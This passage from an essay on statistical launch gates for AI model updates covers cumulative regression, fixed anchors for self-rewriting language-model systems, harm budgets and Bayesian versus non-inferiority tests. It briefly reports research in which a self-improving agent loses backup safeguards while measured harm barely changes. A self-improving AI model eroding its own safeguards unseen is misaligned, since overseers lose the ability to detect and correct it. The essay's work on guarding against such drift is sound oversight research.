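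Software makes the problem worse because companies can update it often. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting companies update AI-based medical software by following a procedure it had approved in advance. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated several such procedures for a diagnostic program, measuring its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). An update was acceptable if it was no more than 5 percentage points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

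In one simulation, each proposed update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next. Every two approvals therefore left both measures 1.25 points worse. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 periods and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table shows the specificity of the last approved model. Sensitivity was almost the same.

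| Each update must be acceptable compared with | Steady decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| The latest approved model | 71.9% | 80.1% |
| The first model | 77.8% | 74.9% |
| Every approved model, with an error budget | 78.1% | 79.9% |
| No updates allowed | 78.7% | 69.7% |

Comparing each update with the latest model failed under steady decline. Comparing it with the first model failed when the program had improved, because the first model's specificity was about 70% and an update could lose most of the gains made since then and still look acceptable. Comparing it with every approved model worked in both cases.

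That policy also had an error budget, which limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 periods. Each test used part of the budget, and that part became available again when the test dropped out of the window. Otherwise, the budget would eventually run out and the policy would stop approving good updates. The policy was slower to approve good updates. When every proposal was 4 points better than the approved model, its average specificity over the period was 75.3%, compared with 77.0% for the policy that checked only the latest model.

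Feng and colleagues conclude that an automatic policy can't provide both a permanent guarantee and quick approval of good updates. They suggest a full review by human experts every couple of years.

### Anchors in TAME

Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, study the same problem in language-model systems that repeatedly rewrite their own prompts. They score each version of the system on several categories of task. A new version's score must stay close to a reference score, which they call the anchor. The anchor can be the incumbent's score, the starting score or the best score so far (the "record").

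Their main theorem limits, with high probability, how far any category's score can fall across all the versions deployed during a run. With a starting anchor, no category falls below its starting score by more than the tolerance plus twice the largest estimation error. With a record anchor, the same limit applies to the fall from the category's best past score. Neither limit grows with the number of updates. The estimation error counts twice because the anchor may be estimated too low and the new version's score too high. An incumbent anchor has no such limit, since each accepted update can lose up to the full tolerance and lower the anchor for the next one.

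In an invented example with two categories and a tolerance of 2 points, the first six updates raise one category from 50% to 80%. Each of the next 25 proposals lowers that category by 1.9 points and raises the other by 3.5. The incumbent anchor accepts all 25, and the first category ends at 32.5%. The starting anchor accepts 16, leaving it at 49.6%, and the record anchor accepts one, leaving it at 78.1%. The average of the two categories ends at 65.0% with the incumbent anchor, 57.8% with the starting anchor and 45.8% with the record anchor, so a developer who cares only about the average would prefer the incumbent anchor.

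In larger simulations, Hamm and Zhang counted a category as lost if it ever fell more than 20 points below its start. When edits that helped some categories often hurt others, the incumbent anchor lost a category in 5% to 15% of runs after 100 decisions, depending on the type of problem, and in 20% to 58% after 300. The starting and record anchors lost one in at most 1% of runs.

Another test used a real language model, Qwen3-4B, which answered math questions in six categories and rewrote its own prompt. Each run had 50 proposed edits. Without an anchor, the system lost a category in 13 of 30 runs. With a starting or record anchor, it did so in none of 30. In one run, the average score rose from 39% to 61% while the score on simple geometry fell from 29% to 8%. All 13 lost categories had recovered by the final prompt, so a check at the end of the run would have missed every loss.

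This is good evidence for checking each category separately, but weak evidence about accumulation. In seven of the 13 runs, the loss appeared with the first accepted edit. The incumbent anchor also lost no category in its 15 runs, and Hamm and Zhang acknowledge that these runs, with about four accepted edits each, were too short for losses to build up. The evidence for a fixed anchor over the incumbent comes from the mathematics and the simulations. None of these experiments involved retraining a model.

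### Error budgets and harm budgets

Several recent gates for self-improving AI systems set a limit for the whole series of updates, but usually on errors rather than harm. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) limit the probability of ever accepting an update that isn't an improvement. If that limit is 5%, one of their schedules allows the first test an error rate of 2.5% and the tenth only 0.045%. This makes a gradual decline in the chosen score very unlikely, but the tests soon become hard to pass. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) ran two versions of this gate 30 times each, with 30 proposed updates per run. The gates accepted a total of three updates across all 60 runs.

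Gao and colleagues propose a more lenient gate, which compares each candidate with the incumbent and limits the expected share of accepted updates that lose more than a set tolerance. Smaller losses don't count as errors, so their formula for the guaranteed final gain subtracts up to the full tolerance for each accepted update. In their experiments, with a tolerance of 10 points, the average largest drop never exceeded 0.27 points, probably because most accepted updates were real improvements. Improvements in coding would not protect a developer whose updates also slowly increase sycophancy. None of the ten half-point regressions would count as an error, so the gate's limit would not restrict them.

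### A posterior for the total regression

A Bayesian gate can apply the idea of a fixed anchor by keeping an old model as a reference. Write C for the candidate's behavior rate minus the reference model's, and T for the largest total regression the developer will accept. A candidate then has to pass a second condition:

P(C > T | data) < q.

The developer should keep the reference model in working order and estimate C by testing the candidate directly against it. With 2,000 responses from each model, this gives a standard error of about 1 point. Adding up the results of all the separate evaluations is less precise because their errors accumulate. After ten updates, the standard error of the sum is 0.88 × √10 ≈ 2.8 points.

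The prior must also change, because several updates can move a behavior further than one can. If the changes from each update are independent, and each has a prior centered on zero with a standard deviation of one point, the total change after k updates has a prior standard deviation of √k points. The table applies both conditions to the series of half-point regressions, with T at 2 points and the standard error held at 0.88.

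| Updates | Total regression (points) | Exceedance probability, latest update alone (one-point prior) | Exceedance probability, total (flat prior) | Exceedance probability, total (√k prior) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 4.4% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5% | 13% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.5% | 29% | 15% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.5% | 50% | 34% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.5% | >99.9% | 99.9% |

With a flat prior, the gate blocks the second update, whose comparison with the reference is 9% against 8%, as in the running example. With the √k prior, it blocks the third. A direct comparison soon reveals steady drift even when the prior is wrongly centered on zero, because the drift grows in proportion to k and the prior's width only in proportion to √k.

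### Charging each launch to a budget

The total can also cover many behaviors at once. The developer sets a budget B for expected harm relative to the reference model, measured with the harm weights described earlier. Each launch is charged the sum, over all behaviors, of

harm weight × posterior mean regression,

and a candidate can launch only if the charges so far, including its own, stay within B. As with Stucchio's limit on expected loss, the true harm from all launches averages no more than B if the prior is right, even if earlier results influenced which updates the developer tried next.

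If the prior is wrong, the amount deducted from the budget for each update will be wrong too. Suppose the budget is 2 points of sycophancy and each update in the series actually adds 0.5. A flat prior deducts 0.5 points per update and allows four launches, which use the budget exactly. The one-point prior deducts 0.28 and allows seven, which actually add 3.5 points. Learning the prior mean from the series would move the deductions toward 0.5. The developer should also test against the reference model regularly and replace the accumulated deductions with the new estimate of the total.

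The charge depends heavily on the loss function. Excess loss over the 2-point tolerance is a poor choice here because, under the flat prior, the charge is only 0.016 points per launch, or 0.16 points for all ten. Counting possible worsening without crediting possible improvement makes the charge too high. A candidate with an observed regression of zero would be charged 0.35 points simply because the measurement is noisy, and the budget would run out before a sixth such launch.

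Linear loss avoids both problems by giving credit for improvements. The developer can then use an improvement to offset later regressions, as with a starting anchor. For grave behaviors, it may be better to withhold this credit and measure every later loss from the best level reached, as with a record anchor.

A harm budget is unnecessary if harm is linear and the developer counts the benefits honestly. If each update solves enough extra tasks to justify half a point of sycophancy, ten such updates are justified too. This reasoning fails if harm is convex. With squared loss, going from no regression to 0.5 points adds 0.25 units of harm, while going from 4.5 to 5 points adds 4.75, which is 19 times as much. A gate that measures only from the incumbent would count 0.25 both times. The reasoning also doesn't apply to a developer that uses only a tolerance and never weighs the benefits.

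Total harm also depends on when each regression launches, because a regression stays in later models until something reverses it. If the ten updates launch a month apart, then by the end of the tenth month the first has done ten months of harm and the last has done only one. A limit on total harm over a year should therefore count a regression more heavily if it launches early.

### Fewer launches and stalled progress

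The most obvious drawback of these gates is that they let fewer updates pass. In Hamm and Zhang's test with a real model, accepting any measured gain in the average raised the final score by 44 points, compared with 37 for the starting anchor and 34 for the record anchor. In one type of simulated problem with strong conflict between categories, the starting anchor gained 2 points, compared with 8 for the incumbent anchor and 19 for accepting any measured gain.

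Progress can also stop completely, which happens with a record anchor when every useful update would reverse too much of an earlier gain. A fixed anchor works better than making each comparison with the incumbent stricter. In the simulations, an incumbent anchor with no tolerance protected the categories about as well as a starting anchor with a 5-point tolerance, but it always produced smaller gains. With moderate conflict, the gains in the three types of problem were 8, 53 and 3 points with the incumbent anchor, compared with 46, 58 and 16 with the starting anchor.

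A developer could refill the harm budget every year so that launches can continue, but that would only slow the decline. A budget of 2 points a year still allows a regression of 10 points over five years. It would be better to refill the budget after a review finds that the gains to users justify the accumulated regression.

Better accounting can't detect harm that the evaluations don't measure. For example, Liu and Long (2026) show in *Masked Erosion* that a self-improving agent can lose backup safeguards with almost no change in measured harm, because the remaining safeguard still works.

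### When the reference model ages

A fixed reference also becomes less useful over time. Users start asking for different things, old test prompts become too easy or leak into the training data, and the old model may not work with new tools. A total regression of 2 points on the original prompts may then be weak evidence about the responses people get now.

Medicine has a similar problem, called bio-creep. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, recommends basing non-inferiority margins at least partly on the original comparisons with placebo, so that small losses can't build up unnoticed. But *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* warns that such margins could be too generous if the drug's advantage over placebo has shrunk since those trials. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* instead compares several lengths of treatment in one trial, which avoids bio-creep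 because no shortened treatment becomes the standard for the next.

AI developers can do this more easily than drug companies. They can run the reference model, the incumbent and the candidate on the same new prompts and score all the responses with the same judge. The comparison then reflects current use, although it excludes tasks the reference model can't attempt.

Even current data may not be enough if conditions keep changing. In another simulation by Feng and colleagues, the models' relative performance rose and fell over time, so an update could look better when tested and perform worse later. The policy that compared each update with every approved model averaged 68.7% specificity over the period, compared with 71.1% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes adjusting how readily the gate approves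 updates based on how earlier approvals turned out. In simulations, this method learned to approve updates less readily when drops in performance were common and to approve good updates quickly when conditions were stable.

The developer will eventually need a newer reference model. If it switches to the incumbent, the regression accumulated so far no longer counts against the tolerance, and bio-creep returns at a slower pace. To avoid this, the developer can test the old and new references on the same prompts before retiring the old one, and subtract the measured regression from the total tolerance. If the new reference is 1.5 points worse and the total tolerance is 2 points, later updates can add only another 0.5 points.

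## How launch decisions differ from those made with frequentist margins

In the running example, the candidate fails the non-inferiority test but passes the Bayesian gate with the one-point prior. Comparing the largest observed regression that each rule allows shows how much the two differ in general.

### The launch limits

With d, s and t as before, the non-inferiority test launches if d + 1.645s ≤ t, so its limit is

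t − 1.645s.

For the Bayesian gate, take a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation τ. The posterior mean is wd and the posterior standard deviation is s√w, with w = τ²/(τ² + s²). At q = 0.05, the gate launches if wd + 1.645s√w ≤ t. Dividing by w gives its limit:

t/w − 1.645s/√w.

Shrinkage discounts the evaluation result, so t/w is larger than t, which raises the limit. The allowance for noise is also larger than in the test, which lowers the limit. In very small samples, the effect of shrinkage is the larger of the two only if the tolerance is more than 1.645 prior standard deviations above zero, as it is here. The gate passes an untested update under the same condition.

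The table applies both formulas to the running example, with a tolerance of 2 points and a prior standard deviation of 1. The last two columns show how often each rule launches a candidate that is truly no different from the incumbent.

| Responses per model | Limit, non-inferiority test (points) | Limit, Bayesian gate (points) | Unchanged candidate passes, test | Unchanged candidate passes, Bayesian gate |
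|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −2.6 | 4.0 | 18% | 92% |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 73% | 97% |
| 20,000 | 1.5 | 1.7 | >99% | >99% |

With 200 responses, the test launches only candidates that look at least 2.6 points better than the incumbent, while the Bayesian gate launches candidates that look up to 4 points worse, twice the tolerance. The gap comes from how each rule treats missing evidence. The test blocks a launch when the evidence is inconclusive, while the Bayesian gate relies on the record of past updates, which implies that only 2.3% of candidates are unacceptable.

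The prior carries about as much information as 1,550 responses from each model, so it has almost eight times the weight of a sample of 200 and about one-thirteenth the weight of a sample of 20,000. As the sample grows, w approaches 1 and s approaches zero, so both limits approach the tolerance and the rules agree about nearly every candidate. They disagree most below about 1,000 responses, where a candidate passes the frequentist test only if the sample shows an improvement. Below about 740, the Bayesian gate accepts some observed regressions larger than the tolerance.

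The disagreement comes from the narrow prior rather than from Bayes' rule. With a wider prior, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the Bayesian limits are −2.5, 0.7 and 1.6 points, close to the test's limits.

A prior centered on zero makes a launch gate more lenient, which may seem odd to A/B testers because it makes their tests stricter. Schultzberg and Frånberg point out that with a fixed sample size, such a prior pushes the false positive rate of a test for improvement below its nominal level. With 2,000 responses and the one-point prior, a rule requiring a 95% probability of some improvement would wrongly approve an unchanged candidate only 1.4% of the time. The prior pulls every estimate toward zero, which makes it harder to rule out zero in a test for improvement but easier to rule out a 2-point regression in a launch gate.

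### The price in false passes

Frequentists judge a gate by how often it passes a candidate whose true regression is exactly at the tolerance. Clinical statisticians call this the type I error rate. For the Bayesian gate it is

Φ(ts/τ² − 1.645√(1 + s²/τ²)),

which gives 76% with 200 responses per model, 33% with 2,000 and 12% with 20,000. The non-inferiority test stays at 5% throughout. For one behavior and a normal prior, the Bayesian gate is simply a non-inferiority test with an error rate of 76%, 33% or 12%.

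A candidate exactly at the tolerance is barely unacceptable, so launching it does little extra harm. Launching a candidate that is truly 3 points worse is more serious. With 200 responses, the Bayesian gate passes such a candidate 63% of the time and the test passes it 2% of the time. With 2,000 responses, the rates are 6% and 0.3%.

Defenders of significance testing object that a Bayesian analysis can hide a high probability of type I error. *Statistical significance and its critics* argues that if clinical trials stopped controlling type I error, as some have proposed, this probability would still be high, but the posterior probability would not show it.

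In *Is control of type I error rate needed*, Arjas and Gasbarra (2023) make the Bayesian argument that a regulator should care less about how often a useless drug would pass than about how likely an approved drug is to be useless. These two probabilities can differ a lot. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of passing a useless drug and an 80% chance of detecting one that works. Then 20% of the positive results are false if one drug in five works, and 36% are false if one in ten works.

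One proposal is to replace the type I error rate with the probability that a positive conclusion is false. A gate with q = 0.05 keeps that probability below 5% if the prior is right, as explained in the discussion of repeated looks.

In the running example, far fewer than 5% of launched updates are unacceptable, because most clear the threshold easily. Suppose the one-point prior is right and a developer tests 1,000 updates with 2,000 responses from each model. About 23 of the updates are unacceptable. The Bayesian gate launches 888 updates, including about 5 unacceptable ones. The non-inferiority test launches 660, of which about one is unacceptable. The Bayesian gate therefore launches about four more bad updates and 224 more good ones. The benefit of the extra good updates outweighs the harm of the extra bad ones even if each false pass is 19 times as bad as a false block, as the 5% threshold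 implies.

### If the prior is wrong

The reply depends on the prior being right. The FDA's 2026 draft guidance offers a way to test that dependence. It distinguishes the analysis prior, which is used in the final calculation, from design priors, which describe how the true effects might be distributed. A company can keep the analysis prior fixed and simulate its decision rule under several design priors, including pessimistic ones.

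The next table does this for the running example. The Bayesian gate always uses the one-point prior. Each figure is the share of launched updates whose true regression exceeds 2 points.

| How true regressions really vary | Bayesian gate, 200 responses | Test, 200 responses | Bayesian gate, 2,000 responses | Test, 2,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
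| Mean 0, standard deviation 3 | 16% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Mean 1.5, standard deviation 1 | 26% | 12% | 9% | 2.2% |

With 2,000 responses, the Bayesian gate's guarantee holds even when the prior is three times too narrow, but it fails when updates have started to make the behavior worse on average, as they might after a developer adds a new reward signal. With 200 responses, the guarantee fails in both cases.

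The test also does badly in one cell, where 12% of launched updates are bad, because a 5% error rate doesn't limit that share. When most candidates are close to the tolerance and good ones rarely pass, many of the few that do pass got through by luck. The test still does better in every row, but it blocks far more acceptable updates. A developer that isn't sure about its prior has reason to look at the error rate too, even if it agrees with Arjas and Gasbarra about which question matters.

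### Tuning a Bayesian gate to a 5% error rate

A common compromise is to keep the Bayesian calculation but adjust its threshold, q, to meet a required error rate. The developer simulates many evaluations of a candidate whose true regression is exactly 2 points and lowers q until the candidate would be launched in no more than 5% of them.

In the running example, setting q = 0.005 nearly matches the non-inferiority test. With 2,000 responses, the launch limit falls from 1.6 to 0.53 points, compared with 0.55 for the test, and the gate passes a candidate whose true regression equals the tolerance 4.7% of the time. The example's candidate no longer launches, because its exceedance probability of 1.5% is above q.

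The tuned gate gives almost exactly the same verdicts as the test it was supposed to improve on. Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019), in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials...*, proved that this has to happen in simple cases. Because the prior is already fixed when the new data arrive, the Bayesian rule amounts to a list of results that lead to approval, whatever the prior contains. For many one-sided questions, the ordinary test already uses the best possible list for a given error rate, so a Bayesian rule with the same error rate can match it but can't beat it.

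One example is a trial of a drug in 40 children, where a response rate of 20% or less would be of no interest. The ordinary 5% test requires 13 children to respond. In an earlier trial, 12 of 40 adults had responded. If the researchers count the adult data at half weight and require a 95% posterior probability, 12 responses are enough, but the false positive rate rises from 4.3% to 8.8%. Raising the requirement to 97% brings the number of responses needed back to 13. Mixture priors and hierarchical models, which borrow less when the old and new data disagree, led to the same result.

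The effect of this kind of tuning is quite clear when a gate tests one behavior at a time, since the prior stops affecting the verdict, though Ji writes that the effect isn't clear and may need more study. It is harder to work out for a gate that pools 20 behaviors, because the false-pass rate for one behavior depends on the results for the other 19. The developer has to simulate many combinations of results and look for the highest rate.

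A 5% test also implies a value of q, which changes with the size of the evaluation. For a developer that believes the one-point prior, using the test with 2,000 responses is equivalent to setting q at 0.53%, which treats a false pass as about 190 times as bad as a false block. With 20,000 responses, the ratio falls to 58. This favors the Bayesian approach, because a developer has no reason to make how bad one mistake is relative to the other depend on the number of responses.

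The prior keeps some of its benefit after the tuning. The posterior mean is still 0.56 points, so the developer can use it in a harm budget or compare it with the gain in solved tasks. The prior can also help with planning. If it is right, the ordinary test passes about 66% of updates with 2,000 responses from each model, and the developer would need about 10,700 from each to raise that to 90%.

However, to pass more acceptable updates with the same data, the developer has to allow more false passes. In its 2010 guidance on device trials, the FDA accepted that a looser limit on false passes may be appropriate when a trial uses prior information. A developer could allow a false-pass rate of 15% at the tolerance. With 2,000 responses, the launch limit would then be 1.1 points, the running example would launch, and an unchanged candidate would pass 89% of the time instead of 73%. A non-inferiority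 test with a 15% error rate would lead to the same decisions, so the prior's role is to justify the 15%.

The planners of a sepsis trial called Tigris planned to use an earlier trial of the same treatment as a prior. *Bayesian methods*, which describes the plan, acknowledges that their analysis would have more than a 5% chance of finding a benefit if there were none. They accepted that risk because tightening the threshold would cancel the gain from the prior.

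### What the FDA draft asks for

In the FDA's draft, a Bayesian trial usually succeeds if

P(treatment effect > a | data) > c.

For a launch gate, the tolerance plays the part of a, and c is 1 − q. The draft describes three ways to choose the two numbers:

- **Tuning to the type I error rate.** In a non-inferiority trial, a comes from the margin, and the company finds the c that keeps the error rate at the required level, typically 2.5%. The FDA suggests this for complicated adaptive trials and for priors that contain no outside information.
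- **Reading the posterior directly.** If the prior accurately summarizes what people knew before the trial, the company can ask whether a 1 − c chance of being wrong is small enough in the circumstances.
- **Weighing benefits and risks.** The company can set a high enough for the benefit to outweigh the risks, or choose the criteria that minimize expected loss.

These approaches give different decisions for the running example. The gate blocks the candidate when tuned to a 2.5% error rate. Under the one-point prior, the posterior probability that the regression is tolerable is 98.5%, which would satisfy even a 97.5% requirement. If the regression is instead weighed against the 2-point gain in solved tasks under the same prior, the candidate launches when the harm weight is below about 3.6.

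The draft also lets a company skip conventional error control if the FDA agrees, but the company must then report other properties of the design. One is Bayesian power, the chance of meeting the success criterion averaged over a prior. In the running example, the Bayesian gate has a Bayesian power of 89% with 2,000 responses. Another is the probability that a positive conclusion is correct, which is the reverse of the shares in the table of design priors.

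Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek, in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, understand the FDA to be dropping type I error control for informative priors while still insisting on it for noninformative ones, which they call a major break from the past. The FDA's draft says only that tuning "may be useful" with noninformative priors. The biotechnology industry group BIO has asked the FDA to specify when it expects tuning, according to RAPS's *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods*.

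Statisticians who favor Bayesian methods have had mixed reactions to the FDA's draft guidance. *Implications of the Draft FDA Bayesian Guidance* (2026) welcomes the draft as the FDA's first proposal of purely Bayesian criteria for judging a design. A blog post, *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), calls it discouraging that the draft lists tuning to the type I error rate first.

European regulators have not settled how to treat the lack of type I error control in Bayesian methods. Van de Ven's *Perspectives on Bayesian statistics in regulatory decision making* listed it among the matters that regulators still needed to think about. The European Medicines Agency's later *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026) was open for comment until the end of April.

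An AI developer could apply the draft's reasoning. If it uses a flat prior, it has no good reason to give up the conventional error rate. If it has a long and relevant record of past updates, it could base its decision directly on the posterior and report how the gate behaves under pessimistic design priors. Most developers of large models have only a handful of comparable updates, so they are closer to the first case. They also lack the outside agency whose agreement the draft requires, so no independent party would have approved a decision to drop error control.

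### More to adjust under pressure

The best practical argument for a plain non-inferiority test is that it gives people less to argue about. Once the developer has chosen the prompts and the judge, only the tolerance and the error rate remain to be set. A Bayesian gate adds a prior and perhaps a grouping of behaviors, harm weights, or both. Reasonable people can disagree about each of these, so a team under pressure to launch can adjust any of them in good faith.

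Suppose a candidate shows a regression of 2.2 points, already above the tolerance, with the usual standard error of 0.88. To get it past the non-inferiority test, the team would have to raise the tolerance to about 3.65 points or the error rate to about 59%, and anyone would notice either change. With a prior standard deviation of one point, the exceedance probability is 12%, so the Bayesian gate blocks the candidate too. But if the team reduces the prior standard deviation to 0.8 points, the probability falls to 4.5% and the candidate launches. Even with a record of 50 past updates, the standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.4 points, so the team could honestly defend choosing 0.8.

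A narrow prior also gives a team a reason to test less, because an unacceptable candidate is much more likely to pass with 200 responses than with 2,000. The non-inferiority test passes unacceptable candidates at most 5% of the time at any sample size, and small samples mainly make it block acceptable ones, so a team that wants to launch a good candidate has a reason to collect more data. The minimum sample size suggested earlier removes the temptation to test very little with a Bayesian gate.

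Teams can change margins and error rates too. The running example would pass the non-inferiority test at a tolerance of 2.5 points or an error rate of 15%. A team could also switch to the no-detected-harm rule, and most readers of a system card would not notice the difference. Relying on experts' judgment also leaves room for discretion. Gelman and colleagues cite a survey of 912 FDA applications, which found that some approvals after a further review rested on new interpretations of old evidence rather than new evidence. They think explicit Bayesian analysis could make such decisions more consistent, because everyone could see what had changed.

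Whether a written prior restrains people or gives them another thing to adjust probably depends on when they write it down.

### Committing in advance

Zhang and colleagues describe a procedure for the non-inferiority test that would also suit a Bayesian gate. The developer keeps an exact copy of the incumbent and fixes the behaviors, scoring method, tolerances and error budget before the final evaluation. If the candidate fails, the incumbent stays and the attempt is over. The developer records the failure, the sample size and the rule it used.

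For a Bayesian gate, the list must also include the prior and the past updates used to set it, the groups, the harm weights, the threshold q, the minimum sample size and the planned looks. In its draft, the FDA asks companies to submit such details before a trial starts, along with the code for any simulations. It also asks them to compare complex designs with simpler ones. An AI developer could do this by reporting the non-inferiority verdict next to the Bayesian one. If the two differ, readers know that the prior or the threshold is the reason.

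Gelman and colleagues suggest that researchers should state the prior clearly and that readers should be able to assess its influence on the result. A sensitivity table shows this influence. The one below gives the exceedance probability in the running example, and a developer could set up the empty table before collecting any data.

| Prior standard deviation (points) | Tolerance 1.5 | Tolerance 2 | Tolerance 2.5 |
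|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 25% | 10% | 3.1% |
| Flat prior | 29% | 13% | 4.5% |

At a 5% threshold, the candidate fails under every prior if the tolerance is 1.5 points and launches under every prior if it is 2.5. The choice of prior changes the decision only when the tolerance is 2 points. Someone reviewing this launch should therefore spend at least as much time on how the developer chose the tolerance as on the prior.

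It also matters who chooses the prior. Arjas and Gasbarra give the two sides of a drug trial separate priors. The regulator approves a skeptical prior, and the drug passes only if the posterior from that prior is good enough. The company chooses a more optimistic prior and uses it only to decide when to give up. At an AI company, a safety team or an outside reviewer could control the prior used for launching, while the product team could control the one used for abandoning a candidate.

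Suppose the reviewer's prior has a standard deviation of 3 points and the product team's has a standard deviation of 1. In the running example, the reviewer's exceedance probability is 10%, so the candidate can't launch yet. The product team sees a 98.5% chance that the candidate is acceptable, so it has no reason to drop the candidate. The two then have to collect more data. If the observed rates held steady, about 3,700 responses from each model would satisfy the reviewer, compared with the 4,200 the non-inferiority test would need.

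A fixed rule can still be wrong, and the developer may learn something during testing that the plan didn't foresee. It would be foolish to launch a model that expert testers find disturbing just because it passed. A sensible policy would let anyone responsible for the launch stop a candidate that passed, but require an outside reviewer's written agreement to launch one that failed. Stopping candidates that passed will delay some good updates, but a team that wants to launch can't use that power to release a model that failed.
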